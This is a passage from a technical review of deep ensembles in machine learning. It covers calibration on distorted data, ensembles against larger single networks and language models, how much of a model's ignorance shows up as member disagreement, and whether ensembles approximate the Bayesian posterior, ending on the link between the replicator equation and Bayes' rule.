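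### Calibration on unfamiliar data

A temperature that suits one set of data may not suit another. The best-known test of this is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks, temperature scaling and several approximate Bayesian methods.

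Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased. The methods had similarly low calibration errors under mild distortion, but the ensembles did best under stronger distortion. The calibration error of temperature-scaled networks rose steeply because their temperature had been fitted on undistorted images. Increasing the ensemble from five members to as many as 50 helped only slightly.

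Ensembles also did best on text from unfamiliar newsgroups and in most tests on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, where the task was to predict clicks. To imitate change over time, the researchers replaced some of the categories describing each advertisement with random ones. When they replaced more than 60%, averaging a single network's predictions over repeated runs with randomly chosen units switched off gave a better Brier score than the ensemble. Temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than leaving the network uncorrected.

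This doesn't rule out temperature scaling for ensembles. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 images and tested them on noisy versions of the test images. The calibration error was 6.6 points for single networks, 15.1 for their ensemble and 1.7 for the same ensemble with a temperature fitted on clean images. But they tested only one kind of noise, and the ensemble's main problem was underconfidence caused by averaging. A correction for that may well carry over to noisy images even if a correction for a single network's overconfidence does not.

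### The case for a single larger network

Ensembles may do well on unfamiliar data simply because they are better classifiers, in which case an equally good single network would do just as well. Ovadia and colleagues tried networks with twice as many filters per layer, but these were no better than the originals under moderate or strong distortion. The experiment therefore couldn't show how a single network as good as an ensemble would do.

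In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles of four or five networks with single networks, using 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. To form the ensembles, they trained five networks for each of ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three designs on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images included new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, photographs from a different source, and artificially corrupted ones.

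They first asked whether disagreement explains why ensembles are more uncertain on unfamiliar images. If the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, then

uncertainty of the ensemble = variance of the members' predictions + average uncertainty of the members

If two members assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to one of two possible labels, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5. The variance between their predictions contributes 0.48 and the members' own uncertainty contributes 0.02.

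Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each was also more uncertain on its own. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain individually, the amount of disagreement was almost the same. The differences were at most a few percentage points, and some were not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore added little information about whether an image was unfamiliar beyond what the members' own uncertainty provided.

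They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of a related design. Both had a Brier score, summed over all ten labels, of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the newly collected photographs. The ensemble and the wider network also tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 for the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new photographs, about as high as between two equally good ensembles.

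The last test concerned robustness. For single networks, plotting accuracy on unfamiliar images against accuracy on familiar ones gives roughly a straight line. An ensemble with extra robustness would lie above that line, but the ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks. The coefficients of the lines fitted to the two groups differed by at most 1%. Ensembles also had no extra robustness in log loss, Brier score or a squared version of the calibration error, and mixing different designs in an ensemble did not help.

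Abe and colleagues still confirm that ensembles beat their own members on unfamiliar data. They recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, because training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. Their evidence undermines the idea that disagreement gives an ensemble protection that a single network can't have. But that evidence comes from image classifiers and assumes that a larger network of equal quality is available. When training data are scarce, making a network larger may not improve it.

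### Language models with limited data

Computing power for training language models is growing faster than the supply of text. To study how to train models when text is limited, Kim and colleagues trained theirs repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted. With a penalty on large weights up to 30 times stronger than usual, larger models did better again. Kim and colleagues estimated that an infinitely large model trained this way would have a loss of 3.43, but an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss.

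If that estimate is right, no single model of any size trained this way can match the ensemble. But the members have to be large enough, since even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would not reach a loss of 3.43. With no limit on the size or number of members, the estimated loss was 3.17.

But Kim and colleagues did use an ensemble to train a small single model that nearly matched it. They generated text from eight 300-million-parameter models, whose pooled loss was 3.32, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run. A single small network can therefore represent most of what the ensemble learned, as Abe and colleagues would expect, but ordinary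 training doesn't produce such a network.

Ensembles also improved test scores. A 3-billion-parameter model further trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6%. One model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%, though with standard settings rather than the ones tuned for the smaller dataset.

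These comparisons do not limit computing power. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed computing budget among larger models, more passes through the data and more ensemble members. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe without ensembles reached its best loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and did worse with a larger budget. Their recipe reached 3.27 with the same budget and less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

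Ensembling accounts for only part of the gain. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a second member becomes worthwhile above about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of tokens. For 100 million tokens this is 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the improvement at 10¹⁹ presumably came from better-chosen training settings. A third member becomes worthwhile at about 7.6 × 10¹⁹. Doubling the data raises both thresholds almost fourfold, so ensembling is worthwhile only when computing power is very plentiful relative to data. For a trillion tokens, the first threshold would be near 9 × 10²⁶ operations, but this is a long extrapolation, because the researchers fitted the rule to datasets of at most 400 million tokens.

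Ensembles help here partly because they delay overfitting. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens. A single model's loss on new text fell until about 9 to 14 passes through the data and then rose, with the rise starting earlier in larger models. Averaging several models delayed the rise and made it smaller. For the same total computation, four models together had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, which means they gave the correct next token a probability about 17% higher, on a geometric average.

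Yang and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified mathematical model. As in the formula for correlated errors, a member's squared error has a part shared with the other members and a part of its own. With long training, the member's own part grows roughly as the square root of training time, while the shared part stays bounded. Averaging divides the growing part by M, so a larger ensemble can train for longer before further passes increase its error. As M grows, the best stopping time increases in proportion to M or to M^(2/3), or approaches a limit, depending on the task. These results assume noiseless data and as many parameters per member as training examples, so they are a plausible explanation of what happens in language models but not a proof.

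### Visible and invisible ignorance

Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't reveal the errors they share, so it is an incomplete measure of ignorance. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tried to estimate how much of a language model's ignorance shows up as disagreement and how much stays hidden.

Even a perfect language model would have some loss, because the next word of a text is rarely certain. This minimum is the irreducible loss, E. Everything above it is reducible loss, which a better model could avoid. For a calibrated model, the reducible loss equals the information about the next token that the preceding text contains but the prediction leaves out, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues identify it with epistemic uncertainty. Since the spread is the members' average loss minus the pooled loss,

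average loss of the members − E = spread + (pooled loss − E)

The spread among members shows only part of their reducible loss. The rest is the pool's own reducible loss, which includes everything that no member has learned, for instance because the models are too small to represent it.

Figures from Kim and colleagues give a rough illustration. Their 300-million-parameter models each had a loss of 3.57 and would have a spread of 0.23 in an unlimited ensemble. Kim and colleagues estimated that the loss would approach about 1.9 with unlimited data. If that is the irreducible loss, each model had a reducible loss of about 1.67, and only about 14% of it showed up as disagreement between models.

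Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured spread mostly with pairs of models, using 72 comparisons between public models and 35 settings for their own small models, which predict text one character at a time. They tested the public models on web text from August 2026 to limit overlap with the training data. They used the geometric pool, whose spread depends only on the members' outputs, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the next token.

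Both parts shrank as the models grew, but at different rates. The researchers fitted a power law to each, in which the quantity is proportional to N^(−exponent) and N is the number of parameters:

| Model family | Exponent for the visible part | Exponent for the invisible part |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, trained on the C4 dataset | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma dataset | 0.152 | 0.256 |
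| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Character-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 |

With the Qwen exponents, a tenfold increase in model size reduces the visible part of the reducible loss by 24% and the invisible part by 47%. If disagreement revealed 20% of the reducible loss before the increase, it would reveal about 26% afterwards. Larger models thus disagree less, but their disagreement reveals a larger share of the remaining reducible loss.

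#### How far to trust the estimates

The weakest point is the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used 0.317 per byte of text, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The value chosen doesn't affect the spread, but it determines the size of the invisible part and how fast that part appears to shrink. For some values in the range, the visible share grows only slightly with model size.

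The form of the law is uncertain too. Fitting one power law to the total reducible loss and another to the spread matches the data about equally well. But under those fits the total falls faster than the spread, so the visible share would eventually exceed 100%, which is impossible. Only tests on larger models can show which form is closer to the truth. The exponents also vary with the fit, and another fit for Pythia gives a visible exponent of 0.138 rather than 0.200.

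Reducible loss can be equated with ignorance only if the models are calibrated. A simple correction that used only the models' own probabilities reduced the loss of 45 public models on held-out text by less than 0.34%. This suggests that the models are well calibrated, although a more elaborate correction might reduce the loss further. The models within each Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi pair differ in their seeds, whereas the Qwen pairs combine models from two generations with different training data.

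#### Disagreement against a single model's uncertainty

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested how to identify the contexts where a model's predictions are worst, using a larger or stronger model as a stand-in for the truth. For the larger public models, spread predicted this better than a single model's uncertainty did. Abe and colleagues, however, found that disagreement added little to single-network uncertainty in image classifiers. The tasks may explain the difference. Most photographs in these datasets have one clear label, so a classifier's uncertainty usually reflects gaps in what it has learned. A language model's prediction may be uncertain simply because many words could come next, and disagreement helps distinguish this from uncertainty caused by such gaps.

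The growing visible share also affects the choice between an ensemble and a larger model. If the fitted laws continue to hold, an ensemble should eventually beat a single model with the same total number of parameters. In the measured comparisons, most ensembles still did worse than the larger model, though the gap generally narrowed with size. Ensembles did beat larger models in some tests on specialised material, such as chess games and mathematical proofs, where members disagreed more. These findings are compatible with the stronger results of Kim and Yang and their colleagues, who trained their models on many passes through a small dataset, giving a larger model more opportunity to overfit.

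### Members that branch late from a shared run

Copying a partly trained network and finishing each copy separately, as Lion and colleagues did with image classifiers, is cheaper than training every member from scratch but gives less variety. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much less in their character-level models and found that the loss of spread follows an approximate law:

share of spread lost = 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

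The law implies that variety disappears quickly. Copies that share the first 0.5% of training lose about 8% of their spread, those that share the first eighth lose 34%, and those that share half lose 63%. Copies that separate with 10% of the run remaining would lose about 82%, but this is an extrapolation, because the latest branches in the experiment separated after 62.5% of training. The law fails at the very end of training, where it gives a loss of 86% for copies that never train separately, even though they are identical and have lost all their spread. It therefore probably understates the loss for very late branches.

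Copies vary even less if engineers freeze the shared model and train only small add-on sets of weights, known as LoRA adapters. Pairs of such copies had between a half and a quarter of the spread of fully trained copies from the same starting point. Large language models are commonly customised this way, and ensembles of these adapters can make predictions look more certain than they are. Whatever the shared model failed to learn before the split is likely to be missing from every copy.

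Rewarding disagreement during training increased the spread among members at every model size, but it also made the members worse by nearly as much, so the ensemble gained little. The reward itself had created most of the extra uncertainty that the spread showed.

### What disagreement reveals about ignorance

For the geometric pool, the division into visible and invisible parts holds for each prediction, not only on average. Because the invisible part can't be negative, the members' expected loss on a prediction is, on average, above the best possible by at least the spread. This holds even if the members are badly calibrated or trained on the same flawed data.

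There is no corresponding maximum. Suppose the context makes the answer certain and two members both give it a probability of 0.5. Their spread is zero, but each has a reducible loss of 0.69. If both give it 0.01, the spread is still zero and the reducible loss is 4.6. A common alternative measure, the uncertainty of the pool minus the average uncertainty of the members, is also zero whenever the members agree, so it can't be used to detect this loss either.

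Disagreement also isn't enough to tell us what would reduce the ignorance. By the usual definition, more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but the spread of the character-level models changed little once they had trained on about 25 bytes of text per parameter. Much of the remaining spread seems to come from the size of the models and the randomness of training rather than a shortage of examples.

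Strong disagreement among ensemble members is therefore a good reason to distrust a prediction, but agreement doesn't justify trust without separate evidence. A user can get that evidence by checking how often unanimous predictions are right on similar cases with known answers. Such a record may not exist for unfamiliar cases, where a warning would be most useful.

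## Whether the members are samples from a Bayesian posterior

If the members of an ensemble were random samples from the posterior, the share of members with some property would estimate the posterior probability of that property. For example, if four out of five networks labelled a photograph "cat", we could estimate that 80% of the posterior probability belongs to networks that choose this label. Whether we can interpret an ensemble this way depends on how training selects its members.

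### The Bayesian model average

A Bayesian prediction draws on every possible setting of a network's weights. Each setting makes its own prediction, which counts in proportion to the setting's posterior probability. The result is the Bayesian model average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The integral averages the predictions of all the settings w, weighting each by its posterior probability given the training data D. If only three settings were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to a label, the model average for that label would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65.

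Nobody can calculate this integral for a network with millions of weights, but random sampling can approximate it. If we draw M settings from the posterior, the probable ones come up more often, so we can simply average their predictions with equal weight. An ensemble uses the same formula. In effect, it replaces the posterior with

q(w) = [δ(w − w₁) + δ(w − w₂) + … + δ(w − w_M)] / M

where δ(w − w₁) is a point mass, a distribution with all its probability on w₁. Putting q in place of the posterior turns the integral into the ordinary average of M predictions. The two methods differ only in where w₁ to w_M come from.

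As *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* explains, engineers often add a penalty on large weights to the log loss. The total is then the negative logarithm of the posterior density, apart from a constant, for a bell-curve prior centred on zero. Gradient descent on this loss moves the weights towards a local peak of the posterior, so *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats an ensemble as an average of point masses at such peaks.

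When a model has many weights, the peak of a distribution over them can be far from a typical sample. Suppose a million weights are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 1,000 units away from it because a million small deviations add up.

### The argument that ensembles approximate the average

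Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not regard their method as truly Bayesian, as *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) notes. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Wilson and Izmailov argued that the method is still a good way to approximate the Bayesian model average, mainly because accurate predictions don't require a faithful approximation of the whole posterior. If two settings of the weights compute nearly the same function, the second adds little to the average, however probable it is. Independently trained members usually occupy different basins and make different predictions, so each adds something new. Variational inference, a standard Bayesian method, typically fits a single bell-shaped distribution to the posterior, so the networks drawn from it tend to share a basin and may make very similar predictions.

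The Bayesian average assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and that we don't know which, so with enough data the posterior narrows to a single hypothesis. Some ensembles don't narrow this way, because they combine simple models into a richer model than any member could represent alone. The members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and an objective, and Wilson and Izmailov expect them to converge as the posterior does.

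They tested the idea on a small problem with one input. To get a nearly exact answer to compare against, they combined 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling from the posterior. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to this answer, even in the gaps between clusters of data, where variational inference was far too confident. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer, but drawing more samples from the variational distribution made little difference.

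The argument has a gap, because varied predictions are not enough. One can approximate an integral with well-chosen points instead of random samples, but each point must be weighted by the probability it represents. An ensemble weights its members equally, which is right only if training arrives at each kind of solution about as often as sampling from the posterior would.

### A comparison with long sampling runs

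*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) measured how close ensembles come to the posterior for a realistic network. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a setting of the weights as the position of a particle. The method gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion across the loss surface, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. A long enough chain of these moves produces samples from the posterior.

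The network was a version of ResNet-20, and the data were 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10. The researchers ran three chains on 512 specialised processors, discarded the first 50 samples from each and kept the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step used the whole training set, for a total of more than 60 million passes through the data. The method is therefore a way to study the posterior, but it is impractical for training networks.

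They compared methods that need less computation with this reference in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods give the highest probability to the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the images. If one method gives two labels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is 0.1. The ensemble had 50 members. The Langevin samplers in the table are stochastic-gradient methods, which add noise to gradient descent on small batches and skip the accept-or-reject step, so they are faster but biased. The first row compares one Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain with the other two.

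| | Agreement, clean images | Total variation, clean images | Agreement, distorted images | Total variation, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Basic Langevin sampler | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
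| Langevin sampler with momentum | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| The same, with a cyclical learning rate | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |

The ensemble was closer to the reference than variational inference was on all four measures, and about as close as the basic Langevin sampler. The best sampler was closer than either. On clean images, the ensemble's agreement with the reference was about 70% of the way from a single network's to a separate chain's, but on distorted images it was only about half of the way.

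High agreement is partly due to accuracy, since two classifiers that both label an image correctly must agree. But accuracy can't fully explain it, because on the distorted images the basic Langevin sampler was more accurate than the ensemble (78.8% against 77.0%) yet agreed with the reference less often.

The ensemble was also more confident than the reference and better calibrated, because the reference was underconfident. On clean images, the reference was more accurate, at 89.6% against 88.5%. On distorted images, its accuracy was only 70.9%, compared with 77.0% for the ensemble and 71.0% for a single network. A closer match to the posterior would therefore have made the ensemble worse on distorted images. The posterior reflects the prior, the architecture and the training data, and none of these guarantees good predictions on images unlike those in the training data.

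The reference chains may not have covered the whole posterior. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities, the variance across the pooled chains was less than 1.1 times the average variance within a chain, which suggests that each chain covered most of the same predictions. But some individual weights differed greatly between chains. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no test can prove that such chains have found all the important regions, and *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) notes that later researchers have questioned whether these chains did.

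### What an unlimited ensemble converges to

With only 50 members, a mismatch with the posterior could simply be due to a small sample. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, proved that more members would not remove it. They analysed an idealised form of gradient descent with tiny steps and no noise, in which the starting weights completely determine where a network ends up. Chance enters only through the starting point. After long training, the distribution of the members is therefore

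q(w) = s₁ δ(w − m₁) + s₂ δ(w − m₂) + …

where m₁ is the solution at the bottom of the first basin and s₁ is that basin's starting mass, the probability that random starting weights fall inside it.

Suppose there are two basins, A and B, with starting masses of 0.7 and 0.3 and posterior masses of 0.2 and 0.8. To keep things simple, assume that all the networks in a basin make the same prediction, with those in A giving a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cat and those in B 0.3. Then

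- the Bayesian model average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42;
- an unlimited ensemble predicts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

A finite ensemble's prediction varies around 0.72, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 for five members, 0.027 for 100 and 0.0027 for 10,000. A five-member ensemble has a 3% chance of containing exactly one network from A, in which case it matches the Bayesian average by luck. As members are added, such a match becomes very unlikely, and the prediction converges on 0.72, which is 0.30 too high. This happens because adding members improves the estimate of the training frequencies, 0.7 and 0.3, rather than the posterior weights, 0.2 and 0.8.

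If the starting weights are drawn from the prior, each basin's starting mass is also its prior mass. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior mass by the average likelihood within the basin and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the average likelihood in B is 9⅓ times that in A, then 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.7 and 2.8 before rescaling, and 0.2 and 0.8 afterwards. The discrepancy arises here because an ensemble omits this step, which has the same form as natural selection. The likelihood affects how each member moves downhill within its basin, but not how many members each basin receives.

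Wild and colleagues proved the result for solutions that are separate points, but they state that the dependence on the starting distribution remains when solutions form connected sets, as they often do in real networks. The noise from small batches can also carry a network into another basin, particularly early in training. This changes the odds of ending up in each basin, but there is no general reason for the new odds to equal the posterior masses.

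The reference chains of Izmailov and colleagues could have a related problem. If each of the three chains stayed in its own region, pooling them equally gave those regions equal weight, regardless of their posterior masses. The chains made similar predictions, which makes a large error of this kind less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Changing the target with noise or repulsion

Adding the right amount of noise to gradient descent does make the posterior the target. In Langevin dynamics, each step is

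new weight = old weight − η × slope + √(2η) × random number

where the slope is that of the negative log posterior and the random number comes from a standard bell curve. The slope pulls a network towards good solutions while the noise keeps it moving, occasionally over a ridge into another basin. For very small steps, the time that a network spends in each region eventually becomes proportional to the region's posterior mass. In the example, it would spend 20% of its time in A and 80% in B, wherever it started. An ensemble of such networks, stopped after long enough, consists of samples from the posterior.

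The training time this requires may be impractically long. Wild and colleagues illustrate the problem with a wave-shaped loss that has 2,000 minima and an ensemble of 20 members. From the same starting points, the members ended up in the same minima with or without noise, because the noise moved them around within a minimum but not out of it. Sixteen of the 20 shared their minimum with no other member. On eight real datasets, neither plain ensembles nor two improved versions consistently gave the best predictions. With so few members and so many minima, the difference between the theoretical targets is barely detectable.

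Repulsion offers another way to change the target. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, let the members influence one another during training. Each member moves in the direction given by

slope of ln(posterior density) − slope of ln(density of members)

The first term draws members towards probable settings, and the second pushes them away from crowded ones. The two terms cancel everywhere when the members are distributed exactly like the posterior. An exact match requires an unlimited number of members, because the method estimates their density from their positions, and a few members give a very rough estimate in a space of millions of dimensions.

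Not every form of repulsion leads to the posterior. Wild and colleagues combined noise with a penalty on similarity between members, and proved that the members converge to a single distribution. This distribution differs from the posterior, and no formula for it is known.

What the repulsion acts on also matters. Members can move apart in weight space without changing their predictions, so D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried repulsion between the members' outputs. On a small problem with one input, this came close to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posterior, whereas plain ensembles and repulsion between weights missed the uncertainty between two clusters of data. Wilson and Izmailov had found that plain ensembles captured this uncertainty well on a similar problem, so results on such small problems seem to depend heavily on the details.

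The results on images were mixed. After training on pictures of clothing, ensembles with repulsion between outputs were better than plain ones at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar. The probability that a random digit received a higher uncertainty score than a random picture of clothing rose from 0.958 to 0.971. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with house numbers, repulsion between outputs lowered the same measure from 0.843 to about 0.79 and accuracy from 85.6% to about 84.8%. Repulsion between weights raised accuracy slightly, to 85.9% at best, but did not make the ensembles better at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar.

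### A prior learned from the data

All these results assume a prior that researchers fix before seeing the data. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, drop that assumption and conclude that ensembles are exactly Bayesian. Empirical Bayes is a family of methods that learn the prior from the data. The version they use chooses the prior π that gives the data the highest average likelihood:

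p(D) = average of p(D | w) over settings w drawn from π

The proof has three steps.

1. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. If the prior can take any form at all, the best choice therefore puts all its probability on settings with the maximum likelihood.
2. If M members all reach that maximum, a prior that gives each of them a probability of 1/M is among the best.
3. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these probabilities by the same likelihood and rescales them. They stay at 1/M, so the posterior equals the prior, and the ensemble's equal average is exactly the Bayesian model average.

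For example, suppose the data have likelihoods of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.005 under three settings. A prior that gives equal probability to all three has an average likelihood of 0.015. Splitting the probability 50–50 between the first two raises the average to 0.02, the highest possible value, and updating on the data leaves that split unchanged.

The mathematics is sound, but its conditions are demanding. One is that the likelihood has a maximum. A classifier that labels every training image correctly can usually lower its loss further by scaling up its last-layer weights, so its likelihood keeps rising without reaching a maximum. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that limiting the size of the weights solves this problem.

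Equal likelihood is harder to achieve. The likelihood of a dataset is a product over all its examples, so tiny differences in average loss produce enormous differences in likelihood. If two members differ by 0.001 in their average log loss on 50,000 training images, their log likelihoods differ by 50, and one likelihood is about 5 × 10²¹ times the other. Bayes' rule would give practically all the posterior weight to one member if their prior probabilities were equal. The two posterior weights would be within 10% of each other only if the average losses differed by no more than about two millionths. Engineers also commonly stop training early or penalise large network weights, and either practice keeps members away from the maximum likelihood.

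Separate evidence supports equal weighting for prediction. When Jordahn and colleagues fitted the members' weights to held-out data, the weights came out almost perfectly equal. This is in line with Wang and Wang's finding that members of the same design are about equally good. But the fitted weights reflect performance on new data, whereas posterior weights depend on the prior and the likelihood of the training data.

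Even when the conditions hold, the learned prior justifies very little. A prior normally limits what we conclude from the data. Here the data determine the prior, which then rules out every network except the members, and updating on the same data changes nothing. The proof also works for M = 1, so a single maximum-likelihood network is exactly Bayesian under a prior that gives it a probability of 1, as are five identical copies. The result therefore can't explain why an ensemble of different networks predicts better than one network, or why one mixture of solutions is better than another. In the two-basin example, if the solutions fit the data equally well, a split of 0.7 and 0.3 is as good by this standard as one of 0.2 and 0.8.

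Step 3 doesn't require good networks. If a prior is confined to a set of networks with exactly the same likelihood, even a very low one, the posterior is the same as the prior.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such a prior may be too strong and trivialises Bayesian inference. They see no contradiction with Wild and colleagues, who keep the prior fixed. More restricted forms of empirical Bayes avoid the problem. If researchers learn only the width of a bell-shaped prior, for example, many networks remain possible and the data still affect how probable each one is.

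### Filling in the posterior around each member

An ensemble also differs from the posterior within each basin, where it represents many good networks by a single one. If ensembles work well because they approximate the posterior, adding networks close to each member should improve them. Jordahn and colleagues tested this by replacing each member with a distribution over similar networks and averaging the predictions of 200 networks, drawn in equal numbers from each distribution.

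They created the clouds in three ways. SWAG fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights that a network passes through as gradient descent continues at a constant learning rate. The last-layer Laplace method varies only the last layer and uses the curvature of the loss to set the cloud's size and shape. The third method refines the Laplace cloud into a more flexible shape. The researchers trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of dataset and network design, covering images, text and molecules, and drew ensembles of different sizes from them. The table ranks the methods from 1 (best) to 5 by how much probability they gave to the right answers, averaged over the datasets. "SWAG centres" means using only the centre of each SWAG cloud, which is again a single point.

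| Members | Plain ensemble | SWAG centres | SWAG clouds | Laplace clouds | Refined Laplace clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Clouds helped a single network a great deal, but with ten or more members the plain ensemble ranked first. Drawing more samples from the clouds did not change this. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, shrinking the clouds improved the predictions in nearly every case. Clouds made large ensembles slightly better at recognising unfamiliar data but worse at predicting on familiar data. These results are compatible with those of Wilson and Izmailov, who found that SWAG clouds improved ensembles most on heavily blurred images or when there were few members.

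A likely reason is that averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident, since Jordahn and colleagues tuned the clouds to make each network's own predictions as good as possible. The clouds were also crude, and two of the three kinds represented uncertainty only in the last layer. The study therefore shows that these clouds don't help large ensembles, but leaves open whether a more accurate approximation of each basin would.

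One way to find out is to sample properly within each basin. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) uses the trained members of an ensemble as starting points for sampling chains, and reports better predictions and shorter running times than an older sampler. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes this family of methods as state of the art for uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks. The chains can explore the area around each member in detail, but unless they also move between basins, pooling them equally leaves each basin with the share of samples determined by the starting weights.

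### The Bayesian claims that survive

The best-supported Bayesian claim is that the ensemble's pooled prediction can come fairly close to the Bayesian model average on familiar images, and closer than variational inference does. This is an empirical finding about particular networks, and the match is worse on distorted images.

Ensemble members are not samples from the posterior under any ordinary prior fixed in advance. If four out of five members have some property, that is no evidence that its posterior probability is 80%. The share estimates how often the training recipe produces a network with the property when only the seed changes. A developer who wants to know what another training run is likely to produce needs this number. It doesn't measure how strongly the data support the property, because no step in building the ensemble gave better-supported solutions a larger share of the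 members.

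## How selection reweights and copies a population

A Bayesian update shifts weight from poorly supported hypotheses to well-supported ones. Natural selection changes the make-up of a population in much the same way, and the basic equations for the two processes have the same form. Building a deep ensemble does not include a step that reweights its members like this.

### The replicator equation and Bayes' rule

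Biologists often describe selection with the discrete replicator equation. It applies to a population of several types, such as genotypes, each of which makes exact copies of itself. If type i has a share xᵢ of the population and a fitness fᵢ, one round of reproduction changes its share to

new xᵢ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄

where f̄ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … is the average fitness of the population. Types with above-average fitness gain share and types with below-average fitness lose it. For a list of competing hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, Bayes' rule is

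P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

where P(E) is the average likelihood of the evidence, with each hypothesis counted in proportion to its prior. The terms correspond one to one:

| Replicator equation | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Share of a type, xᵢ | Prior, P(Hᵢ) |
| Fitness, fᵢ | Likelihood, P(E \| Hᵢ) |
| Average fitness, f̄ | Overall probability of the evidence, P(E) |
| New share | Posterior, P(Hᵢ \| E) |

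This match was noticed independently by Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*. Shalizi treats each new observation as a round of selection in a fluctuating environment. A hypothesis that gave the latest observation a high probability gains share, though it may lose that share at the next observation. Over many observations the fluctuations average out. Under certain conditions on the data and the prior, the share of an inferior hypothesis then shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between its average log loss and that of the best hypothesis available.

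Selection in this sense only reweights. Bayes' rule changes the hypotheses' shares without copying any hypothesis, and a share reaches zero only if the evidence was impossible under that hypothesis.

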